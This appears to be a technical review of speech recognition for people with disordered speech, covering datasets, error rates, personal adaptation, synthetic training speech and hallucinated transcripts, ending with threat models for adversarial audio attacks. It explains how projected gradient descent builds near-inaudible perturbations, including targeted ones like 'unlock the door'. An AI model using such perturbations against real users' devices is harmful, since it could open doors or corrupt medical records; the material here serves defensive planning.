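# Adversarial Robustness of Speech Recognition for Atypical and Disordered Speech

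## Disordered speech, speech recognition and adversarial attacks

Automatic speech recognition turns recorded speech into text or commands. A speech recognition system, or recogniser, learns from many hours of transcribed recordings, mostly of people with typical speech. Recognisers do much worse on atypical speech, meaning speech that differs markedly from most of their training data. Speech can be atypical because of a strong accent or because of a medical or developmental condition such as cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a stroke or stuttering. Speech affected by such a condition is called disordered speech.

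Speech recognisers can also fail because of deliberate attacks. An attacker who can alter the audio may add a faint, specially computed sound that a listener barely notices but that ruins the transcript. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a recogniser stays accurate under such attacks. Both problems can affect the same person. For example, someone with disordered speech and little use of their hands may depend on voice control for the lights, the phone and the front door. Researchers have seldom measured the two problems together, so most of the background comes from speech pathology and machine learning security, two fields that rarely cite each other.

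### How disorders change speech

People with dysarthria know the words they want to say, but the muscles they use to speak are weak, slow or badly coordinated. *Dysarthria in Adults*, a clinical reference page from the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA), groups the effects by the part of the speech system that produces them. Poor breath support shortens phrases and makes the voice fade towards the end. Problems in the larynx make the voice rough, breathy, trembling or flat in pitch. Inaccurate tongue and lip movements make consonants unclear and distort vowels, and air escaping through the nose makes speech sound nasal. Some speakers slow down, others speak in short rushes, and pauses fall in unusual places. Few people have all of these symptoms, and two people with the same diagnosis can sound quite different.

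Stuttering mostly disturbs timing. NIDCD, the US research institute for deafness and communication disorders, describes it as repeated sounds, syllables or words, stretched sounds, and "blocks" in which speech stops. People who stutter know exactly what they want to say. How much they stutter varies over the day. Telephone calls tend to make it worse, and reading aloud can temporarily reduce it. Recordings of people reading sentences may therefore contain less stuttering than the phone calls a recogniser will have to handle.

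Aphasia is a language disorder, usually after a stroke or head injury, that changes the wording itself. NIDCD's *Aphasia* gives examples of the two best-known types. A person with Broca's aphasia speaks in short, effortful phrases that omit small words, and may say "book book two table" to mean that there are two books on the table. A person with Wernicke's aphasia may produce long, fluent sentences that contain invented words and make little sense. Such speech is difficult for a recogniser because a correct transcript of it is improbable English. One stroke may cause both aphasia and dysarthria.

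Clinicians use two overlapping but distinct measures, intelligibility and severity, to describe how much a disorder affects speech. Intelligibility is the percentage of words a listener identifies correctly. It depends on the material and on the listener, so a speaker's daughter will identify more words than a stranger. Severity is an overall judgement, usually given on a scale of labels from "normal" to "profound". In *'You say severe, I say mild'*, Stipancic, Palmer and colleagues (2021) had ten speech-language pathologists rate and transcribe recordings of 52 speakers with ALS and 20 healthy speakers, then worked out which intelligibility scores best separated the severity labels.

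| Severity label | Mean intelligibility | Mean speaking rate (words per minute) | Intelligibility range implied by the cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 97.8% | 173 | above 94% |
| Mild | 91.2% | 135 | 84–94% |
| Moderate | 75.6% | 92 | 69–84% |
| Severe | 55.6% | 71 | 45–69% |
| Profound | 22.4% | 65 | below 45% |

Listeners missed only a few words from speakers in the mild group, but these speakers talked about a fifth more slowly than the normal group, and listeners reported working noticeably harder to follow them. A severity label captures some of this difference, which an intelligibility score misses. The raters agreed closely (a weighted kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement), but severity labels are hard to compare across studies. There is no accepted scheme, and earlier researchers had drawn the lines in different places, using different listening tests, so "severe" in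 one collection of recordings need not match "severe" in another. Identifying the disorder can be harder than grading its severity. *Overview of Automatic Speech Analysis and Technologies for Neurodegenerative Disorders* (Sheikh, Sahidullah and Kodrasi, 2025) reports that agreement among clinicians on the diagnosis can be low, partly because the features of different disorders overlap.

### From waveform to text

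A recogniser starts from a waveform, a list of numbers that tracks air pressure at the microphone, commonly 16,000 numbers for each second of speech. Many systems convert the waveform into a spectrogram by cutting the audio into short overlapping windows, typically 25 milliseconds long, and measuring the energy at each frequency in each window. Others learn their own features from the raw waveform. The best-known is wav2vec 2.0, which learns from untranscribed speech by training to pick out the correct content for hidden stretches of the audio. Either way, the result is a sequence of frames, each covering a few hundredths of a second. An encoder, a large neural network, then converts each frame into a vector that reflects the sound in that frame and the sounds around it.

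There are two main routes from those vectors to text. The simpler one is connectionist temporal classification, or CTC. For every frame the model gives a probability to each character and to a special "blank". A sequence with one choice per frame is a path, and to read a path as text one first merges neighbouring repeats and then deletes the blanks. With a dash for the blank, both "cc-aa-t" and "c-a-ttt" become "cat". As *Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021) sets out, training minimises the negative log probability of the correct transcript $y$ given the audio $x$, where that probability adds up every path $q$ that reads as $y$:

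$$L_{\text{CTC}} = -\ln P(y \mid x), \qquad P(y \mid x) = \sum_{q \to y} \; \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(q_t \mid x)$$

The product over the $T$ frames assumes that, given the audio, the choice at one frame does not depend on the choices at the others. Critics fault CTC most often for this assumption. The merging rule also affects how stuttered speech is transcribed. A stretched sound, as in "mmmilk", can collapse into a single letter. A repeated sound, as in "m-m-milk", has gaps, and if the model puts blanks there, the extra letters stay in the output.

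Another approach uses a decoder, a second network that writes the transcript one word or piece of a word at a time, predicting each from the encoder's vectors and the text it has produced so far. OpenAI's Whisper works this way. Transducers, a third type, process the audio in order, as CTC does, but also use their earlier output. All three designs can use the same encoder. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), which describes recognisers for more than 1,600 languages, starts from wav2vec 2.0 encoders and adds either a single CTC layer or a text decoder.

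Knowledge of which words tend to follow which enters these designs at different points. A CTC model has little of it beyond what the encoder learns in training. *Too Good to Be True* (2026), a study of recognisers as judges of speech enhancement, reports that this makes CTC models prone to linguistic mistakes. Engineers often add a separate language model to re-rank candidate transcripts. A decoder contains such knowledge by design. Some current recognisers use a large language model as the decoder, which, as *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) points out, has already learned from huge text collections and could work as a text model on its own. CTC remains in use, however. *Design of the IBM Granite 5.0 TurboCTC ASR Model* (2026) presents a CTC recogniser with 470 million parameters that was the fastest on the Open ASR Leaderboard in September 2026. Its designers used a large language model only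 during training, as a teacher that passed some of its knowledge to the smaller network.

For disordered speech, this knowledge can restore a word whose consonants have blurred, but it can also replace what the person said with something more probable. The same replacement may happen when an attacker has blurred the consonants.

### Counting errors

The standard measure of accuracy is the word error rate (WER). One aligns the recogniser's output with a reference transcript and counts substituted words $S$, deleted words $D$ and inserted words $I$. With $N$ words in the reference,

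$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Suppose someone says "please turn on the kitchen light" and the recogniser returns "turn on the chicken light now". It has deleted "please", substituted "chicken" for "kitchen" and inserted "now". These three errors in six words give a WER of 50%. If a person who stutters says "lights off", repeating the first sound, and the recogniser returns "let let lights of course", it has made three insertions and one substitution. The reference has only two words, so the WER is 4/2, or 200%. WER can exceed 100% because the number of insertions has no upper limit, and each error raises the WER more in a short command because the denominator is small.

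The character error rate (CER) applies the same count to characters. Writing "of" for "off" counts as one whole word wrong under WER but as one character in three under CER. Neither measure reflects meaning. Alsayegh and Masood (2025) note in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* that writing "medication" for "medicine" is penalized as much as writing "medication" for "celebration".

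Three defensible ways of averaging WER give different results for the two utterances above. Pooling their words gives 7/8, or 87.5%. Averaging the two utterance scores gives 125%. Capping each utterance at 100% before averaging, as Alsayegh and Masood did to keep a few runaway outputs from dominating the mean, gives 75%.

In September 2025, researchers tested eight commercial services on 732 utterances from TORGO, a public set of recordings that includes eight speakers with dysarthria from cerebral palsy or ALS. They did not adapt the services or tamper with the audio. For the two speakers labelled mild, word error rate (WER) ranged from 0.9% to 7.6% depending on the service, compared with the usual rate of less than 5% for typical speech. The best service reached 17.7% for the two moderate speakers, and no service got below 51% for the four severe speakers as a group. Results varied widely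 even within the severe label, with one speaker's WER averaging 49% across the services and another's 78%. The labels come with the recordings and are not based on a standard clinical test. Language knowledge also caused errors. On severe speech, OpenAI's GPT-4o sometimes switched to another language, and a written instruction to transcribe the English verbatim lowered its WER from 60.1% to 52.9%.

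### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the audio, computed to make a recogniser fail. Write $x$ for the waveform, $\delta$ for the change, $f$ for the recogniser, $y$ for the correct transcript and $L$ for the loss, the number that training tries to make small. The attacker looks for the change that makes it large:

$$\max_{\delta} \; L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$$

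Without the limit $\varepsilon$, an attack could drown the speaker out. For a CTC model, $L$ can be the training loss. This attack is untargeted because any wrong transcript counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a transcript, such as "unlock the door", and minimises the loss for that transcript instead.

One second of audio gives $\delta$ about 16,000 numbers, far too many to search blindly, so projected gradient descent adjusts them in small steps. At each step, the attacker runs the recogniser on the audio, computes the loss and works backwards through the network to find the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each number would increase the loss. The attacker then changes every number slightly in the direction that increases the loss. If $\delta$ now exceeds the limit, the attacker projects it back to the nearest allowed change. The attacker repeats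 this procedure, often dozens or hundreds of times. The method resembles training, except that the attacker changes the audio and keeps the network fixed. The search does not guarantee the worst possible perturbation, so a recogniser that withstands it may still fail against a better search.

For audio, researchers often state the limit as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the energy of the speech relative to that of the perturbation, in decibels. Energy goes with the square of amplitude, so

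$$\text{SNR} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{\|x\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}$$

At an SNR of 20 dB the perturbation has 1/10 of the amplitude of the speech, at 40 dB 1/100 and at 60 dB 1/1000. A higher SNR means a quieter perturbation and makes the attack harder. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 114 difficult listening conditions, used projected gradient descent with SNR limits between 10 and 40 dB. At 10 dB the perturbation has nearly a third of the amplitude of the speech, and a listener would certainly hear it. A fixed SNR also limits the perturbation differently from a fixed $\varepsilon$. If a person speaks at half the amplitude, as someone with weak breath support may, the same $\delta$ lowers the SNR by 6 dB.

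Computing the gradient requires the model's internal parameters, and an attack that uses them is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the parameters and typically submits audio, checks the output and adjusts the audio. Shah and colleagues note that perturbations made for one model sometimes work on another, so the attacker may be able to skip this process. Some perturbations also work on many utterances. Attacks that use these are called universal, and they don't require the attacker to know in advance what a person will say.

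### Two meanings of "adversarial"

Many papers have both "adversarial" and "dysarthric" in their titles. Most of them use adversarial learning to help speakers with dysarthria and do not test adversarial attacks. Adversarial learning is a family of training methods in which two parts of a system are trained toward opposing objectives.

Adversarial training can make a recogniser less sensitive to differences between speakers. Woszczyk, Petridis and Millard (2020), in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, trained a network to recognise ten spoken digits from 15 speakers with cerebral palsy. They added a side branch that classified speech as healthy or dysarthric, and reversed its gradient during training, which pushed the shared layers towards features that do not distinguish the two. When the network had no transcripts of dysarthric speech for training, this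 raised its accuracy from 47% to 64%. When it had them, accuracy reached 75% both with and without the reversal.

The other use is to create training data. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Pre-trained ASR System Fine-tuning for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, trained one network to make recordings of healthy speakers resemble a particular dysarthric speaker, while a second network learned to tell these imitations from real dysarthric speech. Adding the imitations to the training data lowered the WER of a wav2vec 2.0 recogniser from 22.25% to 20.24%. Both teams used UASpeech, a collection of single words, but the "high" group in Woszczyk and colleagues has high severity, while the one in Wang and colleagues has high intelligibility.

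More technical terms are ambiguous too. Wang and colleagues call their altered training recordings "adversarial perturbation" and say that these improve "robustness", but security researchers use the same terms for attacks and resistance to them. "Adversarial training" also has two meanings. In security it means training a model on attacked examples so that it learns to resist them, while in the dysarthria literature it usually means training two networks against each other. The results section is a better guide to the meaning than the title, because a test of an attack reports error rates on audio altered to cause errors, usually with a limit on the alteration, such as an SNR.

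## Building a recogniser for disordered speech

The first step is to lower the error on unaltered audio, because a recogniser that misses half of a speaker's words is of little use to that speaker, however well it resists attacks. Engineers have become fairly good at this. With a few hours of one person's recordings, they can now turn an unusable recogniser into one that the person relies on in daily life. It is harder to predict how well this will work for the next user, because the evidence comes from a handful of flawed datasets.

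### Why disordered speech is hard to learn

The most obvious problem is a shortage of data. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (Condado and Lobo, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained Whisper large-v3 on about 5 million hours of audio. The largest collection of disordered speech open to outside researchers, the Speech Accessibility Project (SAP), has about 1,100 hours.

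Those hours are less useful because the speakers differ from one another. In *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition*, Raja, Ganesan and colleagues (2025) adapted Whisper separately to each of eight speakers with dysarthria, then tested every model on all eight. WER averaged 36.5% on the speaker each model was adapted to and, going by their table of results, about 57% on the other seven. The model adapted to one woman had a WER of 135.5% on a man, compared with 59.2% for the model adapted to him.

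One person's speech also varies with fatigue and may deteriorate over months. Alsayegh and Masood point out that speech in cerebral palsy is relatively stable, while in ALS it often gets steadily worse, so a model adapted to someone with ALS will probably need fresh recordings.

Recordings are tiring to make. *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (Huber, Kernahan and Waibel, 2026) describes a German speaker with dysarthria who recorded an unusually large amount of read speech, 92 hours. The speaker worked at home, unsupervised and with long breaks, and said the recording would have been impossible otherwise.

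Finally, the reference transcript may be uncertain. For read speech it is usually the prompt, which is accurate only if the speaker read it correctly. For free speech somebody has to write down what they hear, and even the speech-language pathologists in the study by Stipancic and colleagues missed most words from the most severely affected speakers. When the words are clear, the transcriber still has to decide whether to include disfluencies, such as the repetitions in "m-m-milk". In its second recognition challenge, the Speech Accessibility Project avoids this choice by scoring each recording against transcripts with and without the disfluencies and counting the lower error.

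### The recordings available

Three English collections account for most published results.

| Collection | Speakers with a disorder | Size | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| UASpeech | 15 or 16, with cerebral palsy | 103 hours, including 13 healthy speakers | single words |
| TORGO | 8, with cerebral palsy or ALS | about 21 hours, 7.3 of them dysarthric | words, sentences, picture descriptions |
| SAP | about 1,130, with five conditions | 1,090 hours | commands, read sentences, answers to questions |

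The usual figure for the size of UASpeech is misleading. Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022), in *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases*, used the recordings from one of its seven microphones and found an average of 1,887 seconds per speaker, of which 564 contained speech. That makes 14.7 hours for their 28 speakers, or 103 hours across all seven microphones, so the usual figure almost certainly counts every word seven times. Without the duplicates and silences, about 4.4 hours of speech remain, including speech from healthy speakers.

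The usual UASpeech split tests a recogniser on speakers and many words that it has already heard in training. *Differentiable and Severity-invariant Discrete Tokens for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) describes three blocks per speaker, each containing the same 155 common words and a different set of 100 uncommon ones. Researchers train on the first and third blocks and test on the second. Every test speaker therefore also appears in the training data, as do 155 of the 255 test words, although *Bridging ASR and LLMs for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2025) describes the split as speaker-independent. A low WER on UASpeech is weak evidence of how well a recogniser will handle a new user or a new sentence.

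TORGO includes connected speech but has no official split into training and test data. *Training Data Augmentation for Dysarthric Automatic Speech Recognition by Text-to-Dysarthric-Speech Synthesis* (2024) notes that TORGO's speakers read largely the same prompts. Researchers commonly hold out one speaker at a time, but the sentences that speaker reads may still appear in training, read by others. Severity labels also vary between papers, with speaker F03 listed as mild or moderate and M05 as moderate or moderate-severe.

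Both older collections have another flaw that affects comparisons of disordered with typical speech. Schu and colleagues estimated that the ratio of speech to background noise was lower in the dysarthric recordings, by an average of 11 dB in UASpeech and 6 dB in TORGO. They then trained classifiers to tell dysarthric from healthy speakers using only the stretches without speech. Most did at least as well as they did on the speech itself. On UASpeech, one simple classifier scored 81% on speech and 100% on the stretches without it. Part of any difference between the two groups may therefore come from the room or the equipment.

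The Speech Accessibility Project (SAP) is far larger. The University of Illinois runs it with Apple, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, and participants record themselves at home on their own devices. The package described on SAP's *Conduct research through the project* page covers ALS, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome, Parkinson's disease and stroke. Users must sign a data agreement. More data is coming. About 2,000 people had submitted recordings by the end of September 2025, and the project planned to recruit adults who stutter. It can't recruit in Illinois, Texas or Washington because of state privacy laws.

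SAP has weaknesses of its own. *Augmenting Dysarthric Speech Severity Assessment with MOS Supervision* (2026) shows that its intelligibility ratings are heavily concentrated at the level of minimal impairment. Prompts also repeat across speakers, and Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026) measured the effect in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*. Their adapted model had a CER of 2.58% when new speakers read sentences that also occurred in its training data, and 6.42% when they read new ones. Before adaptation, the same model had done worse on the repeated sentences (16.18% against 9.89%), so they were not easier in themselves. Repeated prompts are often short commands, but when Nguyen and colleagues matched the recordings by length, new sentences still produced 1.7 times as many errors.

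There is much less disordered speech data outside English. *CANDOR* (Muller, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) gathered 61 collections in 17 languages and counted 2,057 speakers with dysarthria, 1,236 of them from SAP. Six of the languages, including Tamil and Swahili, have fewer than 25 such speakers each. Some gaps are starting to close. *Enabling Automatic Disordered Speech Recognition* (Wiafe, Ekpezu and colleagues, 2026) recorded 50 hours of Akan from people with a stammer, cerebral palsy, a cleft palate or the effects of a stroke. Google has recordings of about 3,000 speakers from Project Euphonia but has never released them.

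### Using a model as it comes

The simplest choice is a recogniser with no adaptation, which may be enough for mild dysarthria. In Alsayegh and Masood's test of commercial services, the multimodal model GPT-4o made the fewest errors on mild speakers, but its advantage disappeared as severity rose. On severe speech, two conventional recognisers, AssemblyAI and Whisper, had error rates of 51.8% and 52.9%, lower than all four multimodal models, which ranged from 60.1% to 68.8% under default settings. A service tuned for medical vocabulary did slightly worse on moderate speech than the same company's ordinary version, which makes sense because the difficulty lies in the sounds, not the terminology.

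Newer models have brought little improvement. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Moure, Pokel and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 recent systems on 11,218 SAP recordings. The best, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had a WER of 13.4%, compared with 14.4% for Whisper large-v3. Error rose sharply with severity for every model, most steeply for speakers with cerebral palsy or Down syndrome.

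Multimodal models accept written instructions, so a prompt can include information about the speaker. Moure and colleagues tested this with ten models, adding the diagnosis or clinicians' ratings of features such as breathiness and imprecise consonants. The extra information made little difference or worsened the results. To find out why, they gave two of the models another person's clinical profile. The wrong profile had about the same effect as the right one, so the models were reacting to the added text and not to the information about the speaker.

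Published error rates for unadapted models are hard to compare, because the choice of recordings and scoring can affect them more than the differences between systems. Alsayegh and Masood report a WER of 17.7% for Whisper on TORGO's speakers F03 and M05. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DARS*, report 34.7% for F03 and 184% for M05, also with a large Whisper model. Alsayegh and Masood dropped every utterance of fewer than three words and capped the WER of each remaining one at 100%, which probably explains most of the gap. The higher figures are more relevant to a device such as a voice-controlled light switch, which takes two-word commands.

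### Adapting to many speakers

The next option is to continue training a general model on recordings from many people with disordered speech, then use it for someone who was not among them. The new user doesn't have to provide any recordings, and the method works well at SAP's scale. According to the Speech Accessibility Project (2026), its first challenge brought WER down from 18% to 8%. In the second, Nguyen and colleagues' best system reached a WER of 11.7%, against 21.5% for the organisers' baseline. The results of the two challenges are not comparable because the second used a more balanced mix of conditions. Only 13 of the 193 speakers in its hidden test sets have Parkinson's disease, which tends to be among the easier conditions for recognisers.

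Speakers whose speech is recognised worst gain the most from adaptation. Nguyen and colleagues sorted 124 new speakers by how badly Whisper transcribed them, and compared a different recogniser, Parakeet, before and after adaptation. The character error rates below are for sentences that did not occur in training.

| Whisper's CER for the speaker | Speakers | Parakeet before | Parakeet after | Share of errors removed |
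|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 5% | 37 | 2.4% | 1.9% | 20% |
| 5–15% | 38 | 5.6% | 4.0% | 27% |
| 15–30% | 23 | 17.0% | 10.9% | 36% |
| 30% or more | 26 | 51.9% | 30.6% | 41% |

Nearly a third of the characters in the bottom row are still wrong, so group adaptation alone does not give the hardest-to-understand speakers a dependable recogniser. It may also not help the clearest speakers. In Raja and colleagues' experiment on TORGO, group adaptation lowered the average WER from 70.9% to 49.3%, but one mildly affected speaker saw no improvement and another did slightly worse.

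Singh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Cross-Etiology and Speaker-Independent Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, adapted Whisper using only speech from people with Parkinson's disease. WER was 10.7% on new speakers from the same collection and 39.6% on TORGO, whose speakers have cerebral palsy or ALS. Severity may explain more of this difference than diagnosis does, because TORGO has a much larger share of severe speech. On TORGO's three mildest speakers, the model averaged 8.6%, close to the 7% to 8% it achieved for the least affected people with Parkinson's disease.

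WER also varied with the type of speech. In the Parkinson's recordings, it was 7.9% on commands for a digital assistant and 19.3% on spontaneous speech. A team that tests only on read commands will overestimate how well its system handles conversation.

A builder can start from a downloadable model, dys-asr's *parakeet-ctc-0.6b-sapc2*, which has already had this kind of training on SAP. The training cut its WER on the challenge's development recordings from 24.6% to 11.5%. Nguyen and colleagues ran live versions of their system on ordinary processors, with a CER of about 8%. The median delays before the first stable word and after the end of speech totalled roughly 0.9 seconds.

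### Adapting to one person

Personal adaptation trains the recogniser on recordings of its future user, with or without first adapting it to a group of speakers. Raja and colleagues compared the options using Whisper-small and 132 minutes of TORGO speech, and kept the test prompts out of the training data.

| Model | Average WER |
|---|---|
| unadapted | 70.9% |
| adapted to other dysarthric speakers | 49.3% |
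| adapted to the person only | 36.5% |
| adapted to the group, then the person | 36.5% on average, 32.6% at best |

The drop in error that Raja and colleagues highlight, from 71% to 32%, is their "at best" figure. They trained several group models for each speaker, using a different other speaker for validation each time, and the 32.6% apparently comes from starting with whichever model worked best for each person. A builder can't count on picking that model in advance. On average, adapting to the group first made no difference to the final error.

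The two-step route did save recording time. The group-then-person model reached a WER of 36.4% with 128 prompts from the user, while the person-only model needed 256 prompts to reach 37.0%. For somebody who finds recording exhausting, this saving is the stronger argument for the two-step route.

Huber and colleagues adapted Whisper large-v3 to one speaker with a brain disease that damages the white matter. The first 1.4 hours of the speaker's recordings brought most of the improvement, lowering WER from the unadapted model's 128.4% to 15.8%. WER was 10.7% with 22.5 hours and 9.7% with all the recordings.

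Those figures are for fairy tales read aloud. The speaker also used the system in daily life through a phone app and corrected its mistakes, which produced a second test set. On this set, the model trained on 1.4 hours of speech had a WER of 38.0%, more than twice its error on the fairy tales. Training on more read speech closed the gap, and the model trained on all of it reached 7.8%. This figure may be somewhat too low, because the speaker made the reference transcripts by editing an adapted model's output, and small errors are easy to leave in.

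Condado and Lobo's project is closer to what a family could do. Paulo Condado, a researcher with cerebral palsy and dysarthria, recorded 765 sentences in European Portuguese, totalling 3 hours and 22 minutes, and adapted Whisper on a desktop computer. Fernando Lobo wrote 100 test sentences without having seen the training sentences, and Condado recorded them on a different day, so that the model could not benefit from familiar text or a shared recording session. WER fell from 30.4% to 12.4% with Whisper large-v3, and from 49.2% to 17.0% with the smaller Whisper medium. Condado now uses the system to order coffee and to explain research to people who can't follow his speech.

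Recognition may be even more accurate on a device with a fixed set of commands. Nguyen and colleagues found a CER of 0.75% on sentences the speaker had already recorded for training, compared with 5.02% on the same speaker's new sentences. The training and test recordings came from the same sessions, so everyday performance would probably be worse, but it seems sensible to have users record the exact commands they will need.

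Giving a recogniser a few recordings of the same speaker as examples can also personalise it without training. Moure and colleagues cite Agarwal and colleagues, who did this with Gemini 2.5 Flash and reached a WER of about 5% on SAP. If this works as well for severely disordered speech, it would remove much of the engineering, but users would have to send recordings of their voices to a commercial service.

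### Changing all the weights or adding a few

Full fine-tuning changes every number in the model. Low-Rank Adaptation, or LoRA, keeps the original numbers fixed and learns a small correction. For a weight matrix $W$, it trains two thin matrices $A$ and $B$ and uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

where the rank $r$ is the inner dimension of the product $BA$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns and $r$ is 8, LoRA trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million. This takes far less memory, and a service can keep one general model plus a small file for each user. The price is that $BA$ can express only a limited kind of change.

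The two single-speaker studies seem to disagree about whether that limit matters. Huber and colleagues found LoRA 15% to 39% worse, in relative terms, than full fine-tuning on the same data. Condado and Lobo used only LoRA and were very pleased with it. The two studies' conditions differ in several ways.

| | Huber and colleagues | Condado and Lobo |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Whisper large-v3 | Whisper large-v3 and medium |
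| Language | German | European Portuguese |
| WER before adaptation (large-v3) | 128.4% | 30.4% |
| Training speech | 1.4 to 98.6 hours | about 2.9 hours |
| LoRA rank | 8 | 8, after trying 2 to 16 |
| Full fine-tuning for comparison | yes | no |

The results are compatible, because Condado and Lobo showed that LoRA can be good enough but never ran full fine-tuning for comparison. If the penalty that Huber and colleagues measured applied to Condado's speech, full fine-tuning would have lowered the WER from 12.4% to roughly 9–11%. That would be a worthwhile gain, but the system was already usable with LoRA.

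The starting point probably matters most. Huber and colleagues suspect that their speaker's speech was too different from Whisper's training data for the small correction to be enough, and Wu and colleagues' results on TORGO fit this explanation. When they compared both methods on the same recordings, LoRA's WER was about 5% higher in relative terms for speakers with mild dysarthria (2.54% against 2.43%) but 20% higher for those with severe dysarthria (22.35% against 18.63%). The absolute figures are too optimistic, because Wu and colleagues appear to have split the recordings at random, with the same speakers in training and test. This should affect the comparison between the methods less.

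LoRA works well when a model is adapted to a large group of speakers with mostly milder impairments. Moure and colleagues used it to adapt the 24-billion-parameter model Voxtral-Small to SAP speakers and tested it only on people who were not in the training data. WER fell from 13.9% to 6.7%, within a point or two of the best fully fine-tuned systems, though those were tested on different recordings. LoRA is a reasonable first attempt for a user whose speech the unadapted model partly recognises, but full fine-tuning is worth the extra hardware if the model recognises none of it.

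A compromise is to retrain the encoder but not the decoder. Raja and colleagues recommend this, but their tables show only a tiny benefit in person-only models, with a WER of 36.5% against 36.9% for retraining everything. Still, this suggests that most of what a model must learn about dysarthria concerns the sounds.

### Real and synthetic speech

Synthetic speech is a possible alternative to recordings, which are scarce and exhausting to make. It can now imitate dysarthria quite closely, and two studies from 2026 used it to train recognisers.

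Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Dysarthric Speech Synthesis with Patient-Specific Conditioning for Speaker-Diverse ASR Augmentation*, separated the voice from the disorder. Their synthesiser takes the voice from a short sample and the articulation from a set of numbers learned for each patient. It can therefore combine a healthy speaker's voice with a patient's articulation, and create many new speakers from the eight in TORGO. The team held out one speaker at a time, trained Whisper on the others' real recordings, and then added an equal amount of synthetic speech. For the four severe speakers, average WER fell from 41% to 22%. Training on synthetic speech alone also beat no adaptation, but training on real speech alone was better. One concern is that TORGO repeats prompts across speakers, so the recogniser may have been trained on some of the test sentences in other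 voices.

Wu and colleagues trained Whisper on their synthetic speech and got a WER of 8.87%, practically the same as the 8.85% they got from real speech. Recordings were still necessary, because the synthesiser had itself learned from real speech, apparently from the same people who appear in the test. WER fell to 7.75% when the team also synthesised sentences from a separate collection of English text. This finding is more useful because a synthesiser can produce sentences that the speaker never recorded, and Nguyen and colleagues found that adapted models are weak on new sentences.

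For a single user, synthetic speech seems to be a useful supplement to an hour or two of recordings, with the largest gains for severely disordered speech. Tests should still use only real speech, on sentences that appear in neither the real nor the synthetic training data.

### Invented text

A fluent sentence that the speaker never said is harder to spot as an error than a garbled transcript. Recognisers with a text-generating decoder are prone to producing such sentences, often called hallucinations, because the decoder relies on learned patterns of probable text when the audio provides little information.

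The best-known evidence comes from *Careless Whisper*, by Koenecke and colleagues. As Condado and Lobo recount, it showed that Whisper occasionally produced entire phrases nobody had spoken, and did so more often for speakers with aphasia. These additions could have serious consequences, because someone with aphasia may find it hard to read the transcript and notice them, and a relative or doctor reading it would have no reason to suspect them.

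In more recent tests on dysarthric speech, Singh and colleagues found that Whisper repeated or invented text on recordings longer than 30 seconds, the most it can process at once. Cutting long recordings into overlapping pieces helped, but some spontaneous answers still had error rates above 100%. Slow speakers with long pauses will reach the 30-second limit in fewer words than others.

Multimodal models can describe or comment on a recording instead of transcribing it. Audio Flamingo 3 often did this in Moure and colleagues' tests, resulting in a WER of 49.5%. A structured prompt reduced the WER to about 16%. Prompts can also introduce errors. Giving Voxtral-Small clinical details about the speaker made it insert more words.

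Asking a model not to guess has little effect. One of Alsayegh and Masood's prompts told the models to write unclear words as they sounded rather than infer them. Removing that sentence made little difference for GPT-4o or its smaller version on severely disordered speech. The instruction to transcribe the English verbatim, which all the prompts shared, helped.

Some recognisers fail by returning nothing instead of inventing words. Two services from Deepgram did this for 14 of the severe utterances. An empty transcript is frustrating, but for a door lock or a medical note it is much safer than an invented one, because the user knows to try again.

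Standard scoring hides this difference. Alsayegh and Masood, Moure and colleagues, and the SAP challenge all cap the error of each recording at 100%, so a paragraph of invented text scores no worse than an empty transcript. A builder should therefore count inserted words separately, without a cap, and read the worst transcripts. Otherwise an adapted model could have an excellent average WER and still output words the speaker never said.

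## Deciding which attacks to plan for

Once a recogniser is accurate enough to be useful, its builder can consider who might want to make it fail. Researchers have published more attacks than anyone could test, and most of them don't threaten a given device. For instance, an attack that needs the finished recording cannot disrupt a live conversation. The builder can narrow the choice by writing a threat model, a short statement of what an attacker wants, how they can reach the audio, what they know about the recogniser, and what happens to the user if they succeed.

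### Three threat models

The scenarios below are plausible ones, not reports of real attacks.

| | Home or wheelchair control | Live captions | Medical dictation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's aim | cause a command ("unlock the door") or block one ("stop") | make captions blank, unreadable or false | change a word or sentence in the record |
| Access to the audio | sounds played in the room, including from a video | sounds in the room, or the audio of an online meeting | the stored recording, or the training data |
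| Knowledge of the model | probably the public base model but not the personal weights | everything, if the service runs a public model unchanged | the base model, or everything in the case of an insider |
| Harm if the user can't easily repeat or correct | an open door, or a chair that keeps moving | listeners miss or misunderstand what the person said | a wrong entry that others act on later |

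An empty transcript is fairly safe for a voice-controlled door lock but may be the most dangerous failure for a voice-controlled wheelchair, because repeating "stop" takes seconds and a tired speaker's second attempt may be less clear. The threat model should therefore list any fallback that works without speech, such as a switch or a carer within reach.

Captions are hard to check for listeners who cannot follow the speaker's voice. Condado uses his recogniser to explain research to such listeners, and they would have no way of noticing a substituted sentence. He could notice it if he could see the captions, but he would have to interrupt the conversation to correct it.

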